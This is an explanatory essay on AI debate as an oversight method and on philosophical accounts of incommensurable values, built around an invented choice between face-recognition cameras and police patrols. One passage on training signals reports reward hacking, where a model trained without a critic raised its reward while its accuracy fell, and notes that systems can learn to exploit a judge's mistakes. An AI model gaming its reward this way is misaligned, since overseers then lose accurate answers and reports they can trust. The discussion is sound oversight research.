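# Weighing incommensurable values after the facts of an AI debate are settled

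## What is left to decide once the debaters agree on the facts?

AI debate is a method for training or checking AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for tasks too complicated for a person to judge without help. People can often recognise a good answer, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a very long proof or a plan for policing a city. Debate gives a second system, about as capable as the first, a reason to find the flaw and point it out.

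Much of the case for AI debate concerns questions of fact. But in policy and ethics, the debaters may agree about everything that would happen under each option, and the judge would still have to weigh liberty against safety, or the welfare of people now against that of people later. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as the one Irving and colleagues suggest, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

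Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, without anyone having listed every consideration about beaches and temperatures. Each debater has a reason to choose the argument that most damages the opponent's case, so a single short exchange is evidence of how a complete one would have ended. This depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may fail in some settings.

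The same narrowing can settle a dispute over a count, such as how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Debaters could narrow a dispute over police records the same way, from the city to a district to one report that the judge can read.

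There is also a formal version. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. In a debate on question q with one move each, Alice has a winning move if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

meaning that some statement x of hers wins against every reply y. Longer debates add more alternating moves. With perfect play, and a number of moves that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the game can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly, with no opponent to criticise them, gets as far as NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The extra rounds bring harder questions within reach of H, but they leave H as it was. The judge's view of how much liberty counts against safety is part of H.

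### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against itself many times and training makes winning moves more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob, and a weaker model judged. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times and rewarded each player with its share of the votes. If six of the eight went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before penalties for things like overlong critiques. They used both rewards to update the shared model.

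After training, the system can answer without a debate. Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues also propose training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

In either arrangement, the system learns to give answers that win with its judge. If the judge makes regular mistakes, the system may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained the same model without a critic, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The system picks up the judge's weighting of values in the same way. If a judge counts safety very heavily against liberty, training will favour answers that suit that judge, even if the judge never gets a fact wrong.

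### Facts and weights

The different questions in a policy dispute are seldom clearly separated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, describes the dispute over whether AI companions support or replace human relationships as a mixture of causal, definitional and evaluative questions. Resolving it requires finding out what the companions do to people's friendships, settling what "replacing" a friendship would mean, and judging how much that would matter. Debate is well suited to the causal part, and it can push both sides to fix their definitions. The evaluative part depends on weights, meaning how much one value counts against another in reaching a verdict.

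*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the Government Analysis Function's guidance for the UK civil service, separates the work of setting out policy options and how they perform from the work of finding out what stakeholders prefer.

In a debate, the settled facts are the factual claims that both debaters accept or that the judge has been able to check. Many real debates will never settle all the facts that matter. The problem of weighing values begins once those facts are settled, so we assume from here on that they are.

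### Cameras or patrols

In an invented case, a city has to choose between cameras with face recognition and extra police patrols. Alice argues for the cameras and Bob for the patrols. After several rounds, they agree that the cameras would lead to 80 fewer serious assaults a year than the patrols, but 280 more wrongful stops, in which officers stop someone without good reason. The options cost the same and, for now, differ in nothing else that matters.

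Let *a* be the weight of preventing one serious assault and *s* the weight of avoiding one wrongful stop. The cameras are the better option if

80*a* > 280*s*, that is, if *a*/*s* > 280/80 = 3.5.

The figure of 3.5 is the break-even exchange rate between the two values, at which the options come out equal. The cameras win if preventing one assault counts for more than 3.5 wrongful stops. If a judge sets the rate at 10, the assaults prevented are worth 800 wrongful stops, compared with the 280 to be weighed against them, and the cameras win easily. At a rate of 2, they are worth only 160, and the patrols win.

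Governments use this calculation routinely. The UK Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the value a key input would need to take for the recommendation to change to another option, or for a proposal to lose its funding approval, according to the 2018 definition reproduced in Designing Buildings' *Switching value*. In US regulation, economists admit that they cannot yet put numbers on some important benefits, and break-even analysis is one way for analysts to help the officials who must decide, according to Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022). It gives those officials a threshold, but they must still judge whether the benefits exceed it.

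Further facts about assaults or wrongful stops cannot settle how to weigh one against the other. Suppose Alice shows that the average assault victim spends nine days in hospital, and Bob shows that people wrongly stopped avoid the police for months afterwards. The judge now understands both harms better and may well revise the weights, but still needs an exchange rate between days in hospital and months of mistrust. A survey of residents would produce a number, but that number would be a fact about what residents think, and the judge would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

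Better evidence can change the break-even rate. If the cameras turned out to cause 560 extra wrongful stops, the rate would be 7 stops per assault, and a judge who considered one assault as bad as 5 wrongful stops would have to change sides. But the new count would not give the judge a reason for choosing 5.

Ranking one value above another doesn't settle the choice either. A judge with a rate of 3 thinks an assault is three times as bad as a wrongful stop, but should still choose the patrols, because more than three times as many stops as assaults are at stake. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* handles this with "swing weighting", which weights each criterion by both its relative importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it. Here the judge would compare 80 assaults with 280 stops, rather than safety with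 liberty in the abstract.

The judge does not need an exact weight. A judge who cannot decide between 20 and 50 can still choose the cameras. The choice is harder when the weights that seem reasonable run from, say, 2 to 6, or when the judge doubts that any single rate is right.

The formula also makes assumptions that a debater could attack. It gives the 280th stop the same weight as the first. It also leaves out who gets stopped, and 280 stops spread over a city may differ morally from 280 in one neighbourhood. The debaters can settle where the stops happen as a question of fact, but if the pattern matters morally, fairness becomes a third value that needs its own weight. A more basic objection is that some wrongs should not be traded off at any exchange rate, and anyone who holds that view will reject the inequality altogether.

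### When one option is better on every value

A choice needs no weighing if one option is at least as good as the other on every value and better on at least one, because that option comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. Decision analysts call this dominance. Suppose the agreed facts had been that the cameras prevent 80 more assaults and also cause 20 *fewer* wrongful stops. The advantage of A would then be 80*a* + 20*s*, which is above zero whatever rate the judge sets between the two harms. The verdict would follow from the facts, given only that assaults and wrongful stops are both bad. The Government Analysis Function's civil service guide groups the check for dominance with the table of how the options perform, separate from the work on preferences.

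Dominance holds only for the values on the list. Bob could reply that the cameras record everyone who walks past, including people whom no officer ever stops. If privacy counts for anything, A is no longer at least as good on every value, and the values have to be weighed again. The losing side will always have a reason to look for a value missing from the list.

A debater can also look for a better option. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, the debaters choose their own answers, so one might propose cameras with an officer checking every match before anyone acts on it. If this still prevented the 80 assaults, reduced wrongful stops to the level under patrols, and cost no more, it would be strictly better than the patrols. Finding such an option, where one exists, is more useful than arguing at length about the rate of 3.5.

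### What debate experiments have measured

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say this is because politically polarised topics often have no objective answer, which makes it hard to assess whether the judges were right. The one exception they name used subjective questions and measured how persuasive the debaters were relative to their own prior beliefs.

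The questions in their own study concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Human judges picked the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at about 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three of their five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The paper leaves open whether the result carries over to subjects where no program can check the answer.

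This is decent but uneven evidence that debate can help a judge get facts right. In the camera case, an experimenter could use the same methods to test whether judges reach the correct figures of 80 and 280 and work out the break-even rate. The experimenter could not score the final verdict as right or wrong, because there is no answer key for whether preventing an assault outweighs 3.5 wrongful stops.

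Irving and colleagues noted this gap in 2018, when they listed human experiments on value judgement among the work still to do. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also called for tests on value-laden questions where human biases play a role. Some later work sets such questions aside. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, but it restricts the argument to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. Kenton and colleagues count value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. They also warn that their results may not hold there, because without an objective truth to check against, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

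## What does it mean for values or options to be incommensurable?

The camera case could lack an answer key because nobody has found the correct answer, because there isn't one, or because none of the words "better", "worse" and "equal" correctly describes how the cameras and the patrols compare. Philosophers discuss all three possibilities under the heading of incommensurability.

### No common unit, or no ranking

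Incommensurable values or options lack a common measure, but Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the term for many loosely related ideas. Some use it for values that share no unit. Others use it for options that nobody could rank. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) use it in this second sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, where they call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

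These are different claims, so separate terms are useful. We can reserve "incommensurable" for *values* that share no unit. Two *options* are "incomparable" if they stand in no relation of value, and "unranked" if neither is clearly better and they are not exactly equal, whatever the reason.

Two values can lack a common unit and still be ranked. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) compares what a slice of apple pie adds to someone's life with what a lifetime achievement adds. No unit measures both, but the achievement plainly adds more. People often overlook this when they conclude, because liberty and safety have no common scale, that a policy which trades one for the other can never be better than its rival.

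Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this a "nominal-notable" comparison because it sets a feeble example of one value beside a superb example of another. Her main case compares Mozart with a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. No unit of creativity covers both composing and carving, but we can still see that Mozart was more creative. A judge could rank some policing plans just as easily. If the cameras prevented 80 serious assaults and caused one extra wrongful stop, the judge could choose them without an exchange rate between the two harms.

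Incomparable options must also lack a common unit. If a single unit measured everything that mattered about two options, one would have more of it or they would have the same amount, so they could be compared. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund, points out that even without such a unit, one could still describe an option by a list of numbers. The camera case does this, with 80 for assaults and 280 for stops.

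Refusing to trade off some wrongs at any exchange rate, as some people mentioned in the last section do, is different again. If these people believe that avoiding even one wrongful stop matters more than preventing any number of assaults, they can fully rank the two plans and will choose the patrols. James Griffin called this relation "trumping" and counted it as a form of incommensurability, but Andersson and Hsieh point out that it is compatible with precise measurement.

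A ranking must also compare the options in some respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". This may be just a list of everything that matters to the choice. Mozart can be a better composer than Michelangelo, or more creative, but he cannot simply be better. If Alice argues that the cameras are better for public safety and Bob argues that the patrols are better for the city overall, both may be right, and they have not yet disagreed about a ranking because they are comparing the options in different respects.

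### The small-improvement test

Whether two options are equal or unranked, a judge will say that neither is better. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases by making one option slightly better and asking the judge again.

When two bags of flour balance exactly on a scale, one more spoonful in either bag tips it. Equal options should behave in the same way. If A and B are equally good, anything better than A must also be better than B. The argument has four steps, for some fixed respect of comparison:

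1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

It follows that A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equal to B. Chang named the argument, but it is older. Andersson and Hsieh find a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, and a version from 1958 that R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either, so the original two cannot be equal.

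The improvement has to make A+ better than A in the respect the judge is comparing. If Alice offers free parking for the camera operators and parking is irrelevant to the choice, A+ is no better than A and the test is uninformative. The improvement also has to be small, because a large one may put A+ ahead of B even when A and B were unranked.

### Five more assaults

With 80 assaults set against 280 wrongful stops, the cameras and the patrols are equally good if one assault counts as much as 3.5 wrongful stops. Suppose a reasonable judge could count an assault as anywhere from 2 to 6 stops, so that these are the permissible weights. The patrols are better at 2 and the cameras are better at 6, so neither option is better at every permissible weight.

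If the cameras are improved to prevent 85 assaults with the same number of stops, this new option, A+, is better than A at any positive rate, because it does more good and no more harm. But the break-even rate falls only to 280/85, or about 3.3, which is still well inside the range. The table shows how much better the cameras are than the patrols, measured in wrongful stops. A negative number means the patrols are better.

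| Stops per assault | Cameras prevent 80 assaults | Cameras prevent 85 assaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −120 | −110 |
| 3.4 | −8 | +9 |
| 6 | +200 | +230 |

A judge who considers the whole range still cannot say that A+ beats B, so by this test A and B are unranked, not equal. A judge with a fixed rate of exactly 3.5 would consider A and B equal at first, then favor the cameras if they prevented a single extra assault.

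A large enough improvement ends the uncertainty. If the cameras prevent more than 140 assaults, they are better than the patrols at every permissible weight, because 140 × 2 = 280. If they prevent 46 or fewer, they are worse at every permissible weight, because 46 × 6 = 276, which is less than 280. If they prevent from 47 to 140, the options are unranked.

Comparing the options at one rate at a time lets a judge avoid an error that arises when each option is given a range of scores. Preventing 80 assaults is worth between 160 and 480 wrongful stops, and preventing 85 is worth between 170 and 510. These ranges overlap almost completely, which suggests that A+ and A are hard to compare, although A+ is obviously better.

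The arithmetic does not explain why the weights run from 2 to 6. The judge may not know the correct weight, the meaning of "better" may not determine an exact one, or people may be able to reasonably disagree within that range. Philosophers have defended each of these readings, and others.

### A ranking that nobody can see

Perhaps one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the judge cannot tell which. Assaults and wrongful stops affect people in many ways and over many years, so it would be surprising if anyone could weigh them precisely. Some philosophers also argue that rankings are complete because of the logic of comparative words, which they think guarantees that for any two things, one is at least as tall, as red or as good as the other.

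The judge's behaviour in the camera case fits this explanation well. Suppose the true rate is 3, but the judge knows only that it lies between 2 and 6. The five extra assaults would change which plan is better only if the true rate were between about 3.3 and 3.5. That range is so narrow that a sensible judge would still hesitate after the improvement. So someone who doesn't know which option is better will give the same answers as someone who knows that neither is better. To rule out ignorance, a philosopher has to argue that step 1 of the argument is true of the options themselves.

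Chang tries to do this with matters of taste. Someone tastes a sharp cup of coffee and a fragrant cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. This person is the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade before the tea arrives. She answered that we could ask instead which of two dresses someone likes better, with both hanging in front of them.

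The coffee case is good evidence that one option is sometimes neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. But it relies on a person's authority over their own tastes, and no judge has that kind of authority over how much liberty counts against safety in policing. Someone who believes in hidden rankings can therefore accept the coffee case and reject the same conclusion about policing.

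Chang extends the argument with the example of an appointments committee comparing the written work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, argue about it and collect opinions from around the world. They conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the work itself gives them positive evidence for that conclusion, beyond their failure to find a winner. If thorough and competent people often reach such conclusions, anyone who thinks the conclusions are always wrong needs to explain the error.

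She also has a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Take two very different careers, and assume that adding one dollar to the first career's salary can never change it from worse than the second to better. The first career is clearly better if its salary is high enough and clearly worse if its salary is low enough, so there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. If the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make the first career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then change it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption. So at that salary the first career is not better than the second, worse than it, or equal to it.

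Someone who believes in hidden rankings will reject the assumption that one dollar can't make the difference. If there is an exact break-even salary, some particular dollar does make the difference, and we can't tell which. This view is uncomfortable but consistent. For policy questions, I think ignorance of the ranking remains a serious possible explanation, even if it can't explain every unranked pair.

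### Nothing to compare

Raz took the result of the small-improvement test at face value. If the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one, and the two are not equal, then no relation of value holds between them and they are incomparable. This explanation does not assume that the person choosing is wrong or that there is a ranking nobody can detect. On this view, neither plan in the camera case is better, so reflection and further argument will never reveal a better one.

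Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In a separate argument, Raz held that refusing to compare money with companionship is part of having such a relationship. He denied that people who take the money act against reason, as they would if companionship were worth more. In his view, they have chosen a different kind of life, in which that sort of companionship is not available. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's argument also offers little help to the city, which has to choose some way of policing its streets and cannot reject the comparison as insulting.

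A sense of loss is weaker evidence for incomparability than it may seem. Griffin pointed out that people can regret what they gave up even when they know they chose the better option. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. A judge who feels that no number of prevented assaults makes up for the wrongful stops may still be able to rank the plans.

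The main weakness in Raz's inference is that it depends on a premise the test does not establish. The test shows, at most, that three relations fail to hold. Incomparability follows only if there are no other comparative relations. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and argues that it is false.

Nominal-notable comparisons also raise a problem for Raz's conclusion. A difference in values cannot by itself make options incomparable, or Mozart would be incomparable with Talentlessi. A defender of incomparability can answer that only some pairs are affected. On this view, cameras that prevented 200 assaults would be better than the patrols, while cameras that prevent 80 are incomparable with them. The defender then has to explain how the two plans become comparable somewhere between 80 and 200.

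### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs will not settle whether they are. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether the cameras are better than the patrols. The range from 2 to 6 would then contain the different ways of making "better" precise. A claim is definitely true if it holds under all of them, definitely false if it holds under none, and otherwise indefinite.

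Vagueness is easily confused with incomparability. If the plans are incomparable, the claim that the cameras are better is false, whereas if "better" is vague, the claim is neither true nor false. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test cannot separate the two, because a judge who meets a borderline case will also decline to call either option better. Broome's explanation is attractive mainly because it is already widely accepted that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness accounts for unranked options, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

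Broome also tried to show that vagueness leaves no room for rival explanations. His argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle, which Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, states in a form that applies to any comparative. For "better", it comes to this:

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

The idea behind it is that Y seems to rank above X because we can rule out that X is better but cannot rule out that Y is better.

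Suppose the number of assaults that the cameras prevent can vary, and that there is a zone around 80 in which it is definite that neither plan is better and that they are not equal. At some much higher number, the cameras are definitely better. Because "better" is vague, there should be borderline cases between the zone and that number, say at around 140. In these cases, the patrols are definitely not better than the cameras, but it is indefinite whether the cameras are better than the patrols. The collapsing principle then implies that the cameras are definitely better, so these cases are not borderline after all. The zone and the borderline cases therefore cannot both exist. Broome accepts the borderline cases and rejects the zone.

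Luke Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that the principle is either false or empty. Broome retells one of Elson's counterexamples, in which Elson prefers large countries for his holidays. He does not care how large they are, and he has no preference among countries that are not large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. This requires France to be definitely large, because the two are equally good wherever the line between large countries and others is drawn to exclude France. The same reasoning with China in place of Ireland shows that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

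Broome accepts the counterexample and now says that the principle may hold in common cases but not in every case. He also says that Elson's preference is highly contrived, and that the example contains no zone of the kind he rejects, since any country that is neither better nor worse than France is equally as good as France. Other philosophers have proposed a weaker principle, on which Y is definitely either better than X or equal to it. That version is consistent with Elson's case and still rules out the zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Elson agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness, but the collapsing principle is now only modest evidence for that conclusion.

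Broome puts more weight on the idea that options can be unranked to different degrees. Cameras that prevent 85 assaults seem closer to being better than the patrols than cameras that prevent 80. Vagueness explains this easily, because every way of making "better" precise that ranks the original cameras above the patrols also ranks the improved cameras above them, and so do some others. If both versions were definitely not better than the patrols, it would be less clear what "closer" could mean. Broome admits that there might be another way to account for the degrees.

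Chang argues that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word, because people settle the two differently. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is borderline. Any acceptable way of drawing the line will do, so Jack may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. Now suppose they have to compare Mozart and Michelangelo by creativity. If Jack decides that Mozart was more creative and Jill decides that he was not, they really do disagree, and each can give reasons. They may also disagree about how much originality should count.

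This fits the camera case. If one judge uses a rate of 3 and another uses 5, they won't think they have merely chosen different meanings for "better". But the objection is incomplete, because Chang acknowledges that people would argue seriously about where to draw the line in a borderline case if something important depended on it, such as a tax on bald people. She therefore asks us to imagine Jack sorting with nothing at stake. A judge choosing how to police a city can't set the stakes aside, so the disagreement might be serious because of them. Chang also allows that there could be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always remain open to argument, though nobody has yet explained what it would be.

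### Parity

Chang proposes that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Derek Parfit had suggested something similar with an example of two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. The First Poet and the Novelist are roughly equal, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First without being better than the Novelist. Parfit insisted that this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were perfectly clear. Chang reads him as loosening the three familiar relations of better, worse and equal, whereas she wants to add a fourth.

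Her case for it is the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The argument then goes:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative.
2. A long series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in one respect.
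3. A change that small cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

The same chain of steps applies to the camera case. If the cameras prevent 141 assaults, they are better than the patrols at every permissible weight, so the plans are comparable. If lowering the number of assaults prevented by one never makes the plans incomparable, they are still comparable at 80, where neither is better and they are not equal.

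The argument depends mostly on step 3, and Chang accepts that this step has exceptions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's welfare against another's, so that a situation is better only if someone gains and nobody loses. Write the welfare of two people as a pair of numbers. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the first number in the second pair gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one respect has made the options comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where people can trade the relevant considerations off against each other. The camera case seems to qualify, because at any given rate some number of assaults makes up for the extra stops.

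Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument fails anyway. The argument closely resembles an ancient puzzle: a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Each step in the puzzle looks harmless because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Step 3 of the chaining argument may look harmless for the same reason, if "comparable with Mozart" has no sharp boundary either.

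Chang saw this danger and argued that unranked cases are not borderline cases of "better". Elson replies that this does not remove the danger. Mozart and Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable, as Raz holds, even if the boundary between comparable and incomparable cases is vague. Chang's arguments about Jack and Jill do not rule this out. If the boundary is sharp, one small change does determine whether two things are comparable, so step 3 is false. Either way, someone who believes in incomparability has no new reason to abandon it. Chang does argue that "comparable" is not vague, because two things seem either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, but she is not sure that this reason is decisive.

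Elson's criticism seems right, but as he says, it shows only that this argument cannot establish parity, not that parity is false. Chang has since given a positive account of parity in *Hard Choices*, which describes the difference between two options by its size and by whether it favours one of them. If one option is better, the difference favours it; if they are equal, the difference is zero; if they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. She expects parity when options are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like a well-written but derivative essay and an original but careless one that both deserve a B.

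Parity also behaves differently from equality. The improved cameras may be on a par with the patrols, and the patrols on a par with the original cameras, even though the improved cameras are better than the original ones. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that parity can't be represented by giving each option a range of scores. It remains unclear whether this fourth relation has to be basic, since Erik Carlson has defined parity using only the three familiar relations, and Rabinowicz has defined it using preferences.

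### Many permissible rankings

Rabinowicz starts from what it is reasonable to prefer. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. The range from 2 to 6 then describes the rankings that reasonable judges may hold, and each judge can have a complete ranking.

This explains the small-improvement test simply. A+ is better than A because every reasonable judge must prefer preventing 85 assaults to preventing 80, other things being equal. But A+ is not better than the patrols (B), because some reasonable judges still prefer the patrols.

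Rabinowicz's account also allows for more relations than Chang's four. Faced with two options, a person may prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. Any combination of these attitudes could be permissible, as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz presents these as logical possibilities, and some may never occur.

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2022) uses the same idea to measure how close one option comes to being better than another. The larger the proportion of permissible rankings that place A above B, the closer A is to being better than B. If almost all do, A is "almost better". This explains the degrees of closeness without appealing to vagueness, which weakens Broome's argument that only vagueness explains them easily.

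The proportion depends on how we measure the range. The cameras are better at any rate above 3.5 stops per assault, which is 62.5% of the range from 2 to 6. But we could equally describe the weights in assaults per stop, from 1/6 to 1/2, and then the cameras are better on only about 36% of the range. Preventing five more assaults raises the first figure to about 68% and the second to about 41%. The improvement helps the cameras on both scales, but whether they are better on most of the permissible rankings still depends on the scale. The exact degree therefore means little unless we have a reason to prefer one scale.

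Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their account partly to avoid the conclusion in population ethics that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call the proposal a step forward but argue that avoiding the conclusion this way has serious drawbacks. Their criticism concerns this application, so the account could still be right about the cameras.

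Rabinowicz requires each person's preferences to be free of cycles, so nobody may prefer the cameras to the patrols, the patrols to the improved cameras, and the improved cameras to the original ones. Broome asks why this combination is forbidden if each preference is permissible by itself. The usual answer is that someone with cyclic preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. But Broome wanted the ban on cycles to explain what is wrong with choosing one's way to a worse outcome, and it cannot do so if that outcome is the only reason for the ban. Rabinowicz answers instead that preferring one thing to another means favouring it more, and "more" cannot be cyclic. Broome replies that anyone who seems to choose in a circle must then have changed their mind, which is permissible.

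Something must also determine the permissible range. If 2 is a reasonable rate and 1 is not, the line between them is probably vague, so someone who accepts permissible rankings may also need some of Broome's vagueness.

### Has a judge who picks the cameras made a mistake?

Suppose the judge picks the original cameras, which prevent 80 assaults and cause 280 wrongful stops. If there is a hidden ranking, the verdict may be wrong. If preventing one assault is in fact worth 3 wrongful stops, the prevented assaults are worth 240 wrongful stops, fewer than the cameras cause. The verdict would then be wrong even if the judge had reasoned as well as anyone could and did not deserve blame.

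If the plans are incomparable, neither is better, so the judge did not miss a better option. Raz thought that such a choice can still be justified, since there are good reasons for each plan and neither is worse. Chang thinks that reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, so the judge has picked arbitrarily. Both would agree that the judge has not chosen the worse plan.

On Broome's account, it can be borderline whether picking the cameras was permissible, so there may be no definite answer to whether the judge was wrong. But if the judge picks the cameras today and next week picks the patrols over the improved cameras, at least one of those verdicts is wrong whatever the exchange rate. The first is right only if the rate is at least 3.5, and the second only if it is about 3.3 or less. There may still be no fact about which verdict was wrong.

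If the plans are on a par, a judge can pick the cameras without making a mistake, and Chang thinks the judge can even create a reason for one plan by committing to it. But the judge would be wrong to announce that the cameras are *better*, or to call the plans equal and treat one more prevented assault as a tiebreaker.

When many rankings are permissible, the pick is acceptable if it comes from a ranking that a reasonable judge could hold, such as one with a rate of 4. A judge with a rate of 10 would also pick the cameras, but that rate is outside the permissible range. Nobody could detect this from the verdict, only from a different case, such as one where the cameras prevented just 40 assaults for the same 280 stops. Every permissible rate would then favour the patrols, but this judge would still pick the cameras.

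## What may a judge choose when neither option is better?

Suppose the judge concludes from the debate about cameras and patrols that neither plan is better, but that they aren't equal either. The city still has to police its streets. The judge could pick a plan arbitrarily, toss a coin, propose something in between, leave things as they are for now, or commit to one plan in a way that gives it new support. Some of these responses look harmless in a single case but cause trouble across many cases.

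### Several eligible options

Raz thinks it is unusual for people to act on whatever option they believe the strongest reasons support. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, his "basic belief" is that reasons typically rule some options out and leave several eligible, each with something good to be said for it. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, concludes that reasons alone cannot explain what people want, and that the person's will has to select among the eligible options.

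In the camera case, both plans are eligible because each is better at some permissible weights. Cameras that prevented only 40 assaults would not be eligible. A judge who chooses the patrols can point to the 280 wrongful stops they avoid, but cannot show that this outweighs the 80 assaults.

Chang doubts that the will can play this role if the options are incomparable. In *Hard Choices*, she discusses Raz's example of someone who can have a pear or a banana and wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting the pear is a reason to have it, but thinks the want can make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it belonged in the original comparison, and the pear was better all along. If it is irrelevant, she argues, bringing it in afterwards changes the question.

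Raz can answer that either choice was rational anyway, so the person's want only has to explain which one they made. That answer seems adequate for a choice between fruits, but it is less satisfactory for a judge, whose personal liking for technology should not influence how a city polices its residents.

### Picking and tossing a coin

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing, in which differences in someone's preferences determine which option they take. People pick when there is no such difference, as with two identical tins of soup.

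Chang uses "picking" only for choices between equal options. Someone who picks one of two tins has concluded that they are equally good, so taking either makes sense. If two options are incomparable, the chooser has no such conclusion to act on. Chang calls an arbitrary selection between them "plumping" and places it outside rational agency.

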